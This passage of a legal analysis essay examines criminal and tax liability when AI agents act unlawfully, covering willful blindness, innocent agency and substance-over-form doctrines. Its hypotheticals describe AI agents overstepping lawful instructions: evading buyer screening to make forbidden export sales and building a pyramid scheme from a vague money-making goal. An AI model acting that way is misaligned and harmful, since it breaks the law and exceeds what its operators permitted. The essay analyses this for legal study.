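Krook would convict that user as an accessory or a conspirator. If the workers know nothing of the crime, both grounds are doubtful, because there may be no other offender to assist and no one else to conspire with. Innocent agency is the safer basis. Krook explains the doctrine well and applies it to the hired workers, but not to the user behind both them and the agent. He also does not discuss section 2(b), which would cover that user directly. The section applies regardless of the number of intermediaries, so it would also cover a user who directs a team of agents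 to commit a crime.

Krook's discussion of agents that go further than their orders relies on a 1985 decision under which an accomplice was guilty of a further crime if they had foreseen it as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2016, in R v Jogee, and foresight is now only evidence of intention.

The unidentified user is a problem of detection. A masked burglar may never be caught, but that does not leave a gap in the law of burglary. Krook's gap is real, however, when an agent turns to crime after a lawful instruction. Krook imagines a user who types "make me lots of money" and returns to find that the agent has built a pyramid scheme. Section 2(b) does not apply, since the user did not willfully cause a fraud, and there is no human employee to punish instead.

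Krook proposes making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. He suggests modelling this on the English statute that makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does. He would also create an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, and make developers strictly liable for risks to society as a whole, as chemical manufacturers are for pollution. He rejects punishing the AI itself, because the user could open a new chat and carry on.

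The offence of bypassing safeguards would add little where the user already intends a crime, and Krook concedes that it could burden researchers who test those safeguards. Strict liability for well-known risks would make more difference, because it would apply to the user who typed the vague instruction. But it would punish people who meant no harm, and they could not easily tell in advance which risks a court would consider common knowledge.

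### The four test cases

In the ordered case, section 2(b) defeats the manager's defence because the manager intended and caused a sale that would have been an offence if the manager had made it in person. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* reaches the same result for users in general, whose liability it considers essentially unchanged by AI. It notes that export-control offences may require proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. An order to route goods through a reseller is good evidence of that knowledge, and the system the manager typed it into may have kept a copy.

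The goal-only manager caused the sale in the sense that the agent would not have made it without the revenue target. The difficulty is whether the manager did so "willfully". International law has a useful test for this. Coco explains that a person can intend a result without desiring it if they know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A manager who knew that only forbidden sales could meet the target might satisfy this test, but one who knew only that the target was very hard to meet probably would not.

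Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts should look for evidence of human fault in the goal the agent pursued, what it could predict and which safeguards it had. This might show that the agent had predicted where the goods would end up. The prosecutor would still have to connect that prediction to the manager, who may never have seen it.

In the unforeseen case, the manager has no guilty mind, so section 2(b) does not apply. The outcome could be different for a strict liability offence if the prosecutor treated the agent as the exporter's tool, because the prosecutor would then have to prove only that the exporter made the sale. Relying on section 2(b) would still require proof of a mental state, because under McGee the section requires willful causing in addition to whatever the offence itself requires. The label given to the agent could therefore decide such cases, although Coco considers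 it unimportant.

The unmonitored case is the closest. One of the decisions behind section 2(b) was Giles, in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a bank teller who had let unsuspecting colleagues make false entries in the bank's books. Like the manager who switched off the screening, the teller stood back while others did the act, but he knew that the entries were false. The manager had been warned only that goods might be reaching the listed buyer, and made sure not to find out. If recklessness were enough for the offence, the warning would strongly support a conviction. Where the offence requires knowledge, the prosecutor must persuade the court that a suspicion the manager deliberately left unconfirmed amounts to knowledge.

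## Willful blindness

Criminal courts treat a person as knowing a fact if the person believes it is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. This doctrine, called willful blindness, is meant for people who, like the manager in the unmonitored case, make sure not to find out.

The classic example of willful blindness is an innkeeper who believes his guests are gambling in the back room and arranges never to go in. The doctrine appeared in English law in the early 1860s, as the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) recounts in the patent case Global-Tech v. SEB. The court had endorsed a similar idea in 1899. A statute forbade bank officers to willfully certify cheques that the customer's account could not cover, and the court held that an officer who purposely kept himself ignorant of the balance would violate it.

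### Jewell and the Model Penal Code

The best-known American decision on willful blindness is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell and a friend testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered them $100 to drive a car into the United States. The friend refused because the offer did not sound right to him, but Jewell accepted. He checked the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an empty space he could not explain, and he looked no further. A secret compartment behind the trunk held 110 pounds of marijuana.

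The offences required Jewell to have acted "knowingly". The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if he had not actually known about the marijuana, as long as his ignorance resulted entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Nine of the thirteen appeal judges upheld the conviction. They reasoned that if only positive knowledge counted, drug traffickers would exploit the rule, because many couriers could truthfully testify that they did not know what they were carrying.

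The majority relied on the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted for legislatures to adopt. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows that a fact exists if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The person need not have avoided finding out more. A manager who thinks that goods are very probably going to the listed buyer knows it under the Code, whether or not anyone switched off the logs.

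Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. He accepted the Code's definition but objected that the jury instruction mentioned neither the high probability nor the exception for an honest contrary belief. In his example, a mother on holiday in Mexico gives her child a gift-wrapped package, and the child decides to take it home without learning what is inside. The child deliberately avoids the truth but is innocent because the child has no reason to suspect drugs. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, addresses both omissions by requiring awareness of a high probability as well as deliberate avoidance, and by excluding defendants who actually believed there were no drugs or who were simply careless or foolish.

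### The Global-Tech test

Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied SEB's deep fryer and supplied the copies to Sunbeam for sale in the United States, where SEB had a patent. Pentalpha was liable for inducing infringement only if it knew that Sunbeam's sales infringed the patent.

The evidence of knowledge was indirect. Pentalpha had copied a fryer sold overseas, and its president, John Sham, knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no American patent markings. Sham then had a lawyer assess whether Pentalpha was free to sell its fryer, but did not tell the lawyer it was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court could not imagine any motive for withholding this fact except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

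The court took its test from criminal cases in the lower courts. It has two requirements. A defendant:

1. "must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists";
2. "must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

"Subjectively" means that the defendant must actually have held the belief, even if a reasonable person would have held it. The court intended the two requirements to distinguish willful blindness from recklessness and negligence, which are easier to prove. For the exporter's manager, the mental states differ as follows.

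| Mental state | The manager's position |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Is aware that the goods are going to the listed buyer |
| Willful blindness | Believes this is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it |
| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of it |
| Negligence | Does not know of the risk, but should |

The appeals court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" that a patent existed. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk may be much less than a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without actively trying to stay ignorant. It still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha because the evidence would have satisfied the stricter test.

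According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* was the first case in which the Supreme Court held that willful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge. The standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

### Is blindness as bad as knowledge?

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that a willfully blind person is as culpable as one who knows. Applied to the exporter's manager, the argument goes like this:

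1. People who knowingly do something forbidden are culpable because they are aware of what they are doing and do it anyway.
2. A manager who believes that the goods are very probably going to the listed buyer, and lets the sales continue, has nearly the same awareness.
3. The manager lacks final proof only because of steps they took to avoid receiving it.
4. Those steps do not excuse the manager. They were an attempt to break the rule and escape the penalty.
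5. The manager therefore deserves the same punishment, and a statute that says "knowingly" should cover both kinds of person.

The second step doesn't distinguish the blind manager from a reckless one. Someone who thinks a violation is highly probable and carries on, neither checking nor taking steps to avoid finding out, is also aware of the danger, but under Global-Tech that person is only reckless. The whole difference in blame between recklessness and knowledge therefore has to rest on the deliberate step, and a change to a logging setting is a weak basis for it.

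The fourth step assumes a particular motive. Glanville Williams, a legal scholar quoted by the Ninth Circuit, would have limited the doctrine to defendants who avoided final confirmation so that they could deny knowledge. The Global-Tech test does not mention motive. A courier who leaves a parcel sealed out of fear of the people who hired him seems to meet both of the test's requirements, although he may never have thought about a trial. People may also differ in what they would have done with the truth. It is hard to call a manager who would have cancelled a sale on seeing proof as bad as one who would have shipped the goods anyway.

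Kennedy attacked the fifth step in Jewell, arguing that when the legislature has required knowledge, a court may not accept another state of mind in its place, even one that is equally blameworthy. He made the same objection 35 years later as a dissenting justice in Global-Tech, writing that "willful blindness is not knowledge". His objection resembles Aldridge's complaint about innocent agency, that judges should not stretch an offence to reach people its words do not cover.

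The Jewell majority also had a second argument, which doesn't depend on comparing blame. People ordinarily say they know things they are less than certain of, so someone aware of a high probability that a fact exists already acts "knowingly". This argument is the more convincing of the two, and even Kennedy accepted the Code's version of it. But it makes deliberate avoidance unnecessary for knowledge. The manager's decision to switch off the logs would be only evidence of what the manager believed, whereas under Global-Tech the prosecutor must prove such a step in every case.

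### Belief about agents in general or about one sale

The first requirement refers to belief in "a fact", and the offence determines which fact. For the exporter, it is that goods in a sale are going to a listed buyer. A general belief that AI agents sometimes break rules is not enough. Anyone who reads the news believes that, so every operator would otherwise meet the requirement on the day they deployed an agent.

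The belief need only be as precise as the offence requires. All the judges in Jewell agreed that a courier can be guilty without knowing which controlled drug is in the car, as long as he knows it is a controlled drug. Similarly, a manager who believed that a reseller was supplying some company on the government list would not escape liability by being unsure which one.

The question is harder when an agent makes many sales. An AI agent might make 200 in a morning, while a human sales representative might take a year. Suppose the manager thinks that each of the 200 sales has an independent 2% chance of reaching a listed buyer. The chance that at least one does is about 98%, so the manager is nearly certain that the agent will make a forbidden sale but does not believe that any particular sale is probably forbidden. A prosecutor who charges a specific sale would therefore have trouble meeting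 the first requirement.

In several recent cases, the Supreme Court has considered whether companies are liable for their customers' wrongdoing when they knew about it only in general terms. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the plaintiffs argued that social media companies had assisted a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their platforms. The commentary *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the justices unanimously required conscious and culpable participation, and that doing little to keep the group off the platforms was not enough. In 2025, Mexico lost a similar case against American gun manufacturers. The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns unlawfully, but Mexico had not identified specific criminal sales that the manufacturers had assisted.

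The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). In roughly two years, Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used to infringe copyright. It cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. On March 25 the court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) points out that the majority seemingly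 rejected a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

Two justices agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. Justice Sotomayor would have allowed liability for aiding and abetting, and wrote that a court can sometimes infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Cox's knowledge did not qualify because a notice identified the internet connection but not the person using it, who might have been any member of the family or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

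These decisions help developers more than operators. A developer whose general-purpose model serves thousands of exporters resembles Cox. In copyright law, willful blindness alone can no longer make such a developer liable for its users' infringement, because it is a substitute for actual knowledge, which is itself not enough. Three weeks before the Cox decision, Mukherjee and Chang argued that a general instruction to an agent provides no evidence of specific knowledge or willful blindness. After Cox, better evidence of knowledge would not be enough to make the developer liable for infringement.

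The exporter's manager has a weaker claim to this protection. The agent sold the exporter's own goods on the manager's instructions, rather than selling a service to independent customers whose conduct the company could not control. If the offence requires only knowledge, the prosecutor need not show that the manager wanted the listed buyer to have the goods. Sotomayor's distinction is still useful for reading alerts. The manager learns little about any sale from a message that agents sometimes evade screening, but a message that a certain reseller's delivery address belongs to the listed buyer is close to proof.

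### What counts as a deliberate step

The second requirement separates avoiding a fact from failing to look for it, but this line is less clear in the cases than the test suggests. Jewell only left the hidden compartment alone, and Sham's decisive act was to keep quiet. In Global-Tech the U.S. Supreme Court required "active efforts" to avoid knowledge. But one of the decisions it listed as agreeing with its test described ignorance as deliberate when a defendant had strong notice of crime and "intentionally failed to investigate".

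Disabling an AI agent's logs soon after a warning is the clearest example of willful blindness, since logs exist to record what the agent does. The timing matters because a company may have ordinary reasons to keep fewer records, such as privacy or storage costs. Switching off buyer screening is more ambiguous. It removes a source of information but also an obstacle to the sale, so it may reflect the manager's desire for forbidden business as much as a desire to stay ignorant.

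A manager who leaves alerts unread looks merely indifferent, which is not enough under Global-Tech. A prosecutor has a stronger case if the manager sends the alerts to a mailbox that nobody opens or raises the threshold so that they stop. The manager ends up equally uninformed either way, but the prosecutor can point to these actions as evidence.

Choosing a model known for few refusals makes a violation more likely and may suggest what the manager expected, but it does not in itself hide anything. Participants in the die-roll studies who picked dishonest agents had likewise seen those agents' records. But if an agent declines an order and explains that the reseller supplies a listed buyer, the manager has learned the very fact in question. A manager who responds by switching to a more compliant model has taken a step to avoid hearing more.

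Giving an agent only a revenue target is ordinary management, and not every short prompt is a deliberate step. A prompt is more suspicious when it restricts what the agent reports, for example by telling it to give totals and leave out customers' names. Withholding information from the agent can also be suspicious. Sham asked his lawyer to check for a problem but withheld the fact that would have helped the lawyer find it. A manager does much the same by asking the agent to confirm that its sales are lawful without giving it the government list or the warning about the reseller. The agent's assurance would then be worth very little, and the omission might itself be evidence against the manager.

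### Events that have not happened yet

Jewell could have found the marijuana by looking, because it was already in the car. The goal-only manager who types a revenue target does not know what the agent will do later, and at that point there may be no reseller or sale to find out about.

According to a Model Penal Code comment that the Ninth Circuit reproduced in Jewell, the high-probability rule is meant to apply to existing facts and not to the results of a defendant's conduct, which are still in the future when the defendant acts. New Jersey (2020) makes the same distinction in its criminal code. Awareness of a high probability is enough for existing circumstances, but a person knowingly causes a result only if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. A manager who thinks it 80% likely that the agent will break the law to meet its target may satisfy the first standard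 but not the second.

Global-Tech shows that willful blindness can matter even when the unlawful sales have yet to happen. Sunbeam had not yet sold the fryers when Pentalpha began supplying them, but the patent that made the sales unlawful already existed, and Sham avoided learning about it. In the exporter's case, the comparable fact is the reseller's arrangement with the listed buyer. If the reseller is already buying for that customer, the manager can be willfully blind to the arrangement before the next sale.

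A prosecutor might also argue that the agent's tendency to break rules is an existing fact about the software. This argument may work if the manager has seen test results in which this agent evaded its buyer screening when it was behind target. It is much weaker if the manager only knows that some agents misbehave under pressure, because a tendency that might never lead to a violation is unlike marijuana already in a car.

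In any case, an agent may run for months after someone types the prompt. Once it has made a forbidden sale, a manager who keeps it running and avoids its records is blind to an existing fact, as well as to what the agent may do in the future.

### Evidence in the goal-only and unmonitored cases

A prosecutor has to prove each requirement separately, and the useful evidence differs between the two cases.

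| | Goal-only | Unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a high probability | Forecasts showing that lawful demand could not meet the target; earlier alerts about the agent; messages in which the manager questioned a sudden rise in sales | The exact wording of the warning and the manager's reply; earlier alerts about the same reseller |
| Deliberate avoidance | Prompts telling the agent to leave customers out of its reports; a decision not to give it the government list | A record of who switched off the screening and logs, and when; any reason given at the time; whether logs stayed on elsewhere in the company |

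The manager who set only a goal will usually escape liability on the facts given. The target was very hard to meet lawfully, which may have made a violation likely, but the manager may have expected the agent to fall short. Asking for no details is closer to indifference than to active avoidance. The prosecutor needs more evidence, such as an email from a colleague explaining that only the listed buyer could absorb that volume of goods, followed by the manager's instruction to stop copying them on customer reports.

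In the unmonitored case, the deliberate step is easy to prove if a record of the changed settings survives. Belief is harder to prove, because the warning was only that goods might be reaching the listed buyer, which suggests a risk more than a high probability. A jury could infer the stronger belief from what the manager did next, since people rarely go to the trouble of avoiding a fact they think unlikely. That inference is reasonable but needs care. If avoidance always proved belief, the first requirement would be redundant, and Kennedy's child with the gift-wrapped package would be at risk of liability.

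The manager can answer that the screening rejected too many lawful customers, and can claim to have honestly believed the reseller's assurances. An honest belief is a defence even if it was unreasonable. The prosecutor would have to show that the manager did not hold that belief, but the explanation would look weak if the manager also switched off logs that had no effect on customers.

Company policies can be powerful evidence of what managers had in mind. Just Security describes the prosecution of executives at Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements. Prosecutors relied on company policies, including a cap on the number of reports the company sent to a national centre for missing and exploited children. Two officers pleaded guilty and three more were convicted at trial. The prosecutors had to prove specific intent, which is harder to establish than blindness, and they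 also had evidence that employees had edited advertisements to disguise them. A changed setting is more persuasive when other evidence supports the same conclusion.

If the offence requires only recklessness, ignoring warnings carries a far greater risk of conviction, as a California case in the same guide illustrates. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs despite repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control. The dogs killed a neighbour, and the state's supreme court held that a person could be guilty of murder if they knew their conduct endangered life, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Knoller expected the death. Sanctions and export rules define knowledge in their own ways, which may also change the outcome for the manager.

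### Firms that never look

The Global-Tech test may favor companies that never monitor their agents. Suppose one exporter monitors its agent, receives an alert and switches the monitoring off. A second exporter never installs monitoring, so it receives no alerts and forms no particular belief about its buyers. The first may count as knowing about the forbidden sales, while the second is at most reckless or negligent. A lawyer might therefore advise an unscrupulous company to buy an agent without logs from the start.

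The Model Penal Code has a similar weakness. The American scholar Rollin Perkins criticised it for letting off someone who has notice that goods may be stolen but deliberately avoids finding out and forms no belief either way. Sotomayor saw the same danger in the majority's rule in Cox. She wrote that Cox was now free to abandon its system of warnings and suspensions, since internet providers would not be liable for serving known infringers even if they did nothing to stop them.

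Lawmakers could address willful blindness by imposing duties to inquire. The court in Taamneh remarked that the plaintiffs' claims might have been stronger if they had identified an independent legal duty to remove the Islamic State's content. A law requiring exporters to screen buyers and keep their AI agents' logs could similarly strengthen claims against them, because a company that never looked would already have broken the law. Repeated public incidents might also make it harder for a company to say it saw no reason to look.

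*Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?*, a commentary on Taamneh, argues that the court was wrong to treat the platforms as passive. They had provided services, and a plaintiff need not identify a duty to act when the defendant's own acts contributed to the harm. This criticism applies well to AI agents, because a company that uses an unmonitored agent to sell its goods has acted, even if it never looks at the results. However, showing that the company acted does not prove its mental state.

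A duty to inquire does not fully solve that problem either. A company that fails to screen its buyers is guilty of that failure, which may carry a smaller penalty than knowingly selling to a listed buyer. Some older decisions, mostly under regulatory statutes, treated people as knowing what they would have learned if they had fulfilled a duty to inform themselves. Williams warned that any definition wider than his would make willful blindness indistinguishable from negligence. A legislature can accept that result for exporters if it says so in the statute, but a court applying Global-Tech would still have to decide what the manager actually believed.

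## Substance over form in tax law

Under the rule of substance over form, tax law applies to what an arrangement really does, whatever its legal form, and courts can ignore an intermediary that plays no real part of its own. Tax authorities can therefore often win a case without proving what anybody believed. If this rule governed the exporter's sale, the manager would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

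### The company that lasted six days

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in a second company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money, but if her company had handed them over to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. So in September 1928 she set up a third company, Averill, and had her company transfer the shares to it. Six days after creating Averill, she dissolved it, received the shares and sold them for $133,333.33. The tax statute let shareholders receive stock tax-free in a corporate reorganisation, and her steps met the statute's definition of one.

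The Supreme Court ruled against Gregory in Gregory v. Helvering (1935). It agreed that people may use lawful means to pay less tax, and that Averill, the company she had created, was valid. It disregarded her motive of saving tax and looked at "what actually occurred". Averill had received some shares, passed them on to her and been dissolved without doing any business. The statute was meant for companies reorganising a business, and Gregory had not reorganised one.

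The facts of *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co* (1945), a Supreme Court case, are closer to the exporter's sale. Minnie Miller and her husband owned a company whose only asset was an apartment building. The company had agreed the terms of a sale with its tenants and their relatives. When they met to write up the contract, the company's lawyer warned that the sale would bring the company a large tax bill. The next day the company gave the building to the Millers as a final dividend, and they sold it to the tenants' sister on much the same terms. The court upheld a finding that the company had made the sale. A seller cannot turn its own sale into someone else's by using that person "as a conduit through which to pass title".

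A conduit is an intermediary that passes money or goods along without a real role. The Millers did hold title to the building for a few days, but an AI agent cannot own anything, so for tax purposes its principal is the seller in any sale it makes. Someone who wants an intermediary on paper still needs a person or a company, though they can put an AI agent in charge of the company.

Having an AI agent manage a company would not put the company's income beyond the reach of its owner or the tax collector. In *Corliss v. Bowers* (1930), a man had put property in trust for his wife but kept the power to cancel the trust. The US Supreme Court let the government tax him on the income, because tax depends less on title than on "actual command over the property taxed". An owner who can rewrite an agent's instructions or switch it off has much the same command over what the agent manages.

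### Treating several steps as one

A taxpayer can also divide a transaction into steps that look harmless one by one. Courts sometimes combine the steps under what lawyers call the step-transaction doctrine. Tax Notes, a tax publisher, and the Federal Circuit's *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023) between them set out three tests:

- *End result.* The steps were parts of a single transaction that the taxpayer intended from the outset.
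- *Interdependence.* On a reasonable view of the objective facts, one step would have been fruitless without the others.
- *Binding commitment.* The taxpayer had a binding commitment to take the later step.

The exporter's sale also has two steps. The agent sells to a reseller, who then sells to the listed buyer. In the ordered case the manager intended both sales from the start, so the end result test would combine them. In the unforeseen case no human intended the second sale, but a court could still combine the two under the interdependence test if the reseller would never have bought the goods without the listed buyer to sell them to. The binding commitment test is the easiest to avoid, because it does not apply if the reseller signs no commitment to resell.

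The Federal Circuit set aside the judgment in GSS Holdings because the trial judge had mixed two doctrines. The judge had looked for the taxpayer's intention at the time of a payment in 2011, but the end result test concerns intention at the outset, which the taxpayer dated to 2006 and 2007. An AI agent could make that intention hard to find, because it may work out its second step only after taking the first, in which case nobody had a plan at the outset.

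### The two-part test and its penalties

Congress wrote a related doctrine, economic substance, into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, section 7701(o) gives a transaction economic substance only if:

1. it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its federal income tax effects; and
2. the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from those effects.

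The Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner* recounts that some appeals courts had accepted a transaction if it either meaningfully changed the taxpayer's economic position or had a substantial non-tax purpose. A transaction now needs both, so the government wins if either is missing.

The second requirement concerns purpose, so tax law does give some weight to states of mind. But unlike the mental states in criminal law, this requirement works against someone who leaves the thinking to a machine, because a taxpayer with no purpose beyond saving tax loses the tax benefit. If an AI agent devised a tax shelter that no employee understood, the company using it would struggle to name another purpose, and might fail the first requirement anyway.

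The penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20% of the resulting unpaid tax. It rises to 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction, according to The Tax Adviser's *Penalties under codified economic substance doctrine upheld*. Practitioners describe it as a strict liability penalty, as *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) reports.

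Patel, decided in November 2025, concerned microcaptives, small insurance companies owned by the people they insure. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) reports that a taxpayer must disclose the transaction when filing the return to get the lower penalty rate, and that disclosure after an audit has begun is too late. Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that the Tax Court imposed 40% penalties on another microcaptive owner, Curtis Kadau, in May 2026.

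### Liberty Global

In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on the 2010 provision, according to McElroy, Forst and colleagues in *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine*. The case, *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), concerned a telecommunications company that had found a mismatch between two rules in the 2017 tax reform. Over four days in December 2018, the company carried out a plan called Project Soy. Three internal steps created about $4.8 billion of profits on paper, which the mismatch left untaxed. In the fourth step, an affiliate sold its stake in a Belgian company to the group's British parent. The paper profits let Liberty Global treat the $2.4 billion gain on that sale as a dividend and deduct all of it. The company sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

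Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because every step complied with the code. Two of the three judges held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code's provisions mechanically to obtain a benefit Congress did not intend.

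Judge Eid dissented in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026). The statute applies only to transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant", and she thought the majority had made that phrase meaningless and given the government "a blank check". She would apply the doctrine only where the provision granting the benefit depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive, as the word "reorganization" did in *Gregory*. The Tax Court had also treated relevance as a separate question in *Patel*. The full Tenth Circuit refused in August to rehear the case, though Eid and two colleagues voted to rehear it.

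The Federal Tax Procedure blog post *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) sides with the majority and calls the steps "farcical". The company's admissions make the result easy to accept. Eid's objection is stronger for a taxpayer with a less blatant scheme, who has to guess what Congress would have thought of it.

The judges also disagreed about whether to examine Project Soy as a whole, as the majority did, or step by step, as Eid did. This difference matters more with AI agents because they can easily break a transaction into hundreds of routine steps, and a court that examined each step alone might never find anything wrong.

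### The Duke's gardener and the bought loss

British courts have ruled both ways on whether substance should override form. Four months after Gregory, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the Duke of Westminster's case. The Duke had signed deeds promising regular payments to his gardener and other staff, who were expected to keep working without claiming their full wages on top. He could deduct payments under a deed from his income, but not wages. The Lords accepted the deeds at face value, and Lord Tomlin said that everyone is entitled to arrange their affairs to pay less tax.

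The House of Lords took the opposite approach in *Ramsay* in 1981. A company with a taxable gain had bought a ready-made scheme that produced a matching loss on paper at little real cost. The Lords looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss. Later judges have explained *Ramsay* as a way of reading statutes, in which a court works out the purpose of a tax provision and applies it to a realistic view of the facts. This is close to Eid's position.

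The UK Parliament added a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. It covers arrangements if one could reasonably conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose, but only if nobody could reasonably regard them as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must refer the case to an independent panel before applying the rule, and since 2016 it has been able to charge a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage. A 2016 EU directive requires member states to ignore arrangements that are not genuine and for which a main purpose is to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law.

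Both rules refer to the purpose of the arrangement, and the British one lets a court infer that purpose from all the circumstances. A taxpayer could not easily escape either rule by showing that an AI agent devised the scheme. A circular series of payments that produces only a tax loss has an obvious purpose, even if no human planned it.

### A loan through a treaty country

Suppose a foreign parent company lends its American subsidiary $100 million at 5%, so the subsidiary pays $5 million in interest a year. If the parent's country has no tax treaty with the United States, the subsidiary must withhold 30% of that, or $1.5 million, for the American government.

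The parent could instead lend the money to an affiliate in a country whose treaty removes the tax, and the affiliate could lend it on. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *Treasury finalizes conduit financing regulations under section 881* describes much the same structure as a typical target of the American rules. The table leaves out the affiliate's running costs and local taxes.

| | Direct loan | Loan through the affiliate | After the tax authority disregards the affiliate |
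|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly interest | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| American withholding tax | $1.5 million | None | $1.5 million |
| Left for the group | $3.5 million | $5 million | $3.5 million |

If the economic substance penalty also applied, it would add $300,000, or $600,000 if the taxpayer had not disclosed the arrangement.

In section 7701(l), which the Federal Register (1994) quotes, Congress had authorised the Treasury to write rules for such loans. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conduit financing arrangements*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can treat the interest as if the subsidiary had paid it directly to the parent. Tax Notes lists three conditions: an intermediary links two or more financing transactions, its participation reduces the tax, and it participates as part of a tax avoidance plan. The IRS may consider, for example, whether the affiliate could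 have made the loan without the parent's money and how much time passed between the two loans.

Knowledge does matter for one party in this chain, the borrower, which is liable for failing to withhold the tax only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the loan was a conduit arrangement.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached similar results in February 2019, in a group of Danish cases. Danish companies had paid interest and dividends to companies in Luxembourg and other member states that were ultimately owned by investors outside the EU. EU directives exempt such payments between member states. The court held that national authorities must refuse the exemption to abusive arrangements, even if national law has no rule against them. One sign of abuse is that a company passes on all or nearly all of the money soon after receiving it. Another is a lack of real economic activity,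 which a court can infer from the company's management, balance sheet, costs, staff, premises and equipment.

### An AI agent in charge of the conduit

Suppose the affiliate has no staff, and an AI agent makes all its decisions. The agent assesses the borrower, sets the interest rate, monitors the risk of default and writes the board papers. The group may argue that this makes the affiliate a working lender rather than a letterbox company.

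This should not succeed if the interest still ends up with the parent. The agent may do a lot of work, but the affiliate keeps almost nothing and bears almost no risk. The affiliate's decisions matter only if it had a real alternative, for example lending the $100 million to a stranger or keeping the interest. If the agent's instructions rule out both, it is only processing paperwork.

Paperwork already matters in these disputes. In a legal memorandum, the IRS described a foreign lending company that had one or two employees, office space leased at a management company, and written procedures for granting advances. An AI agent can follow written procedures more faithfully than a part-time employee and produce a credit report for every loan at almost no cost. Courts should probably give such records less weight as they become cheaper to produce.

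The American rules are harder on the AI-run affiliate than on a staffed one. They presume that a related intermediary is not part of a tax avoidance plan if it performs significant financing activities. If it relies on active risk management to qualify, its own "officers and employees" must do the managing, and software is neither. The European factors are more flexible, because the court told judges to take account of the kind of business. A lender with very few staff could have substance if it had its own capital and outside customers, and bore real losses when they defaulted. The agent would explain the small staff but would not add to the substance.

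The agent may even weaken the affiliate's position. Many countries treat a company as resident where its top decisions are made. If the parent's finance department writes the agent's instructions and can overrule it, a tax authority could argue that the affiliate is really managed from the parent's country, and the treaty might no longer apply.

### Can software be a dependent agent?

Companies can benefit because an AI agent is not a person. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office. Under Article 5(5) of the OECD Model Tax Convention, the template for many treaties, a company also has a permanent establishment if a person acting as its dependent agent habitually concludes its contracts, or habitually plays the principal role in contracts that the company routinely approves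 without material changes.

The OECD added the part about the principal role in 2017. Companies had been avoiding the older rule by letting local staff negotiate everything and sending the contract to head office for signature.

An AI sales agent could do everything those staff did. But the convention defines a "person" as including individuals, companies and other bodies of persons, and according to the OECD's commentary, a website cannot be a dependent agent because it is not a person. The same reasoning excludes an AI agent. A server can count as a fixed place of business if it is at the company's disposal, but the company can put the server in another country or rent computing power from someone else.

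A company that replaces its sales team in a country with an AI agent may end its taxable presence there while selling the same goods to the same customers. Looking past form to substance does not help, because the company really has dismissed its staff and there is no sham intermediary to disregard. The obstacle is the word "person", as it is in section 20(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. The company's home country can still tax the profits, so they need not escape tax altogether. Treaty partners could close the gap by adding automated systems to Article 5(5).

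### Carrying the rule over to the exporter

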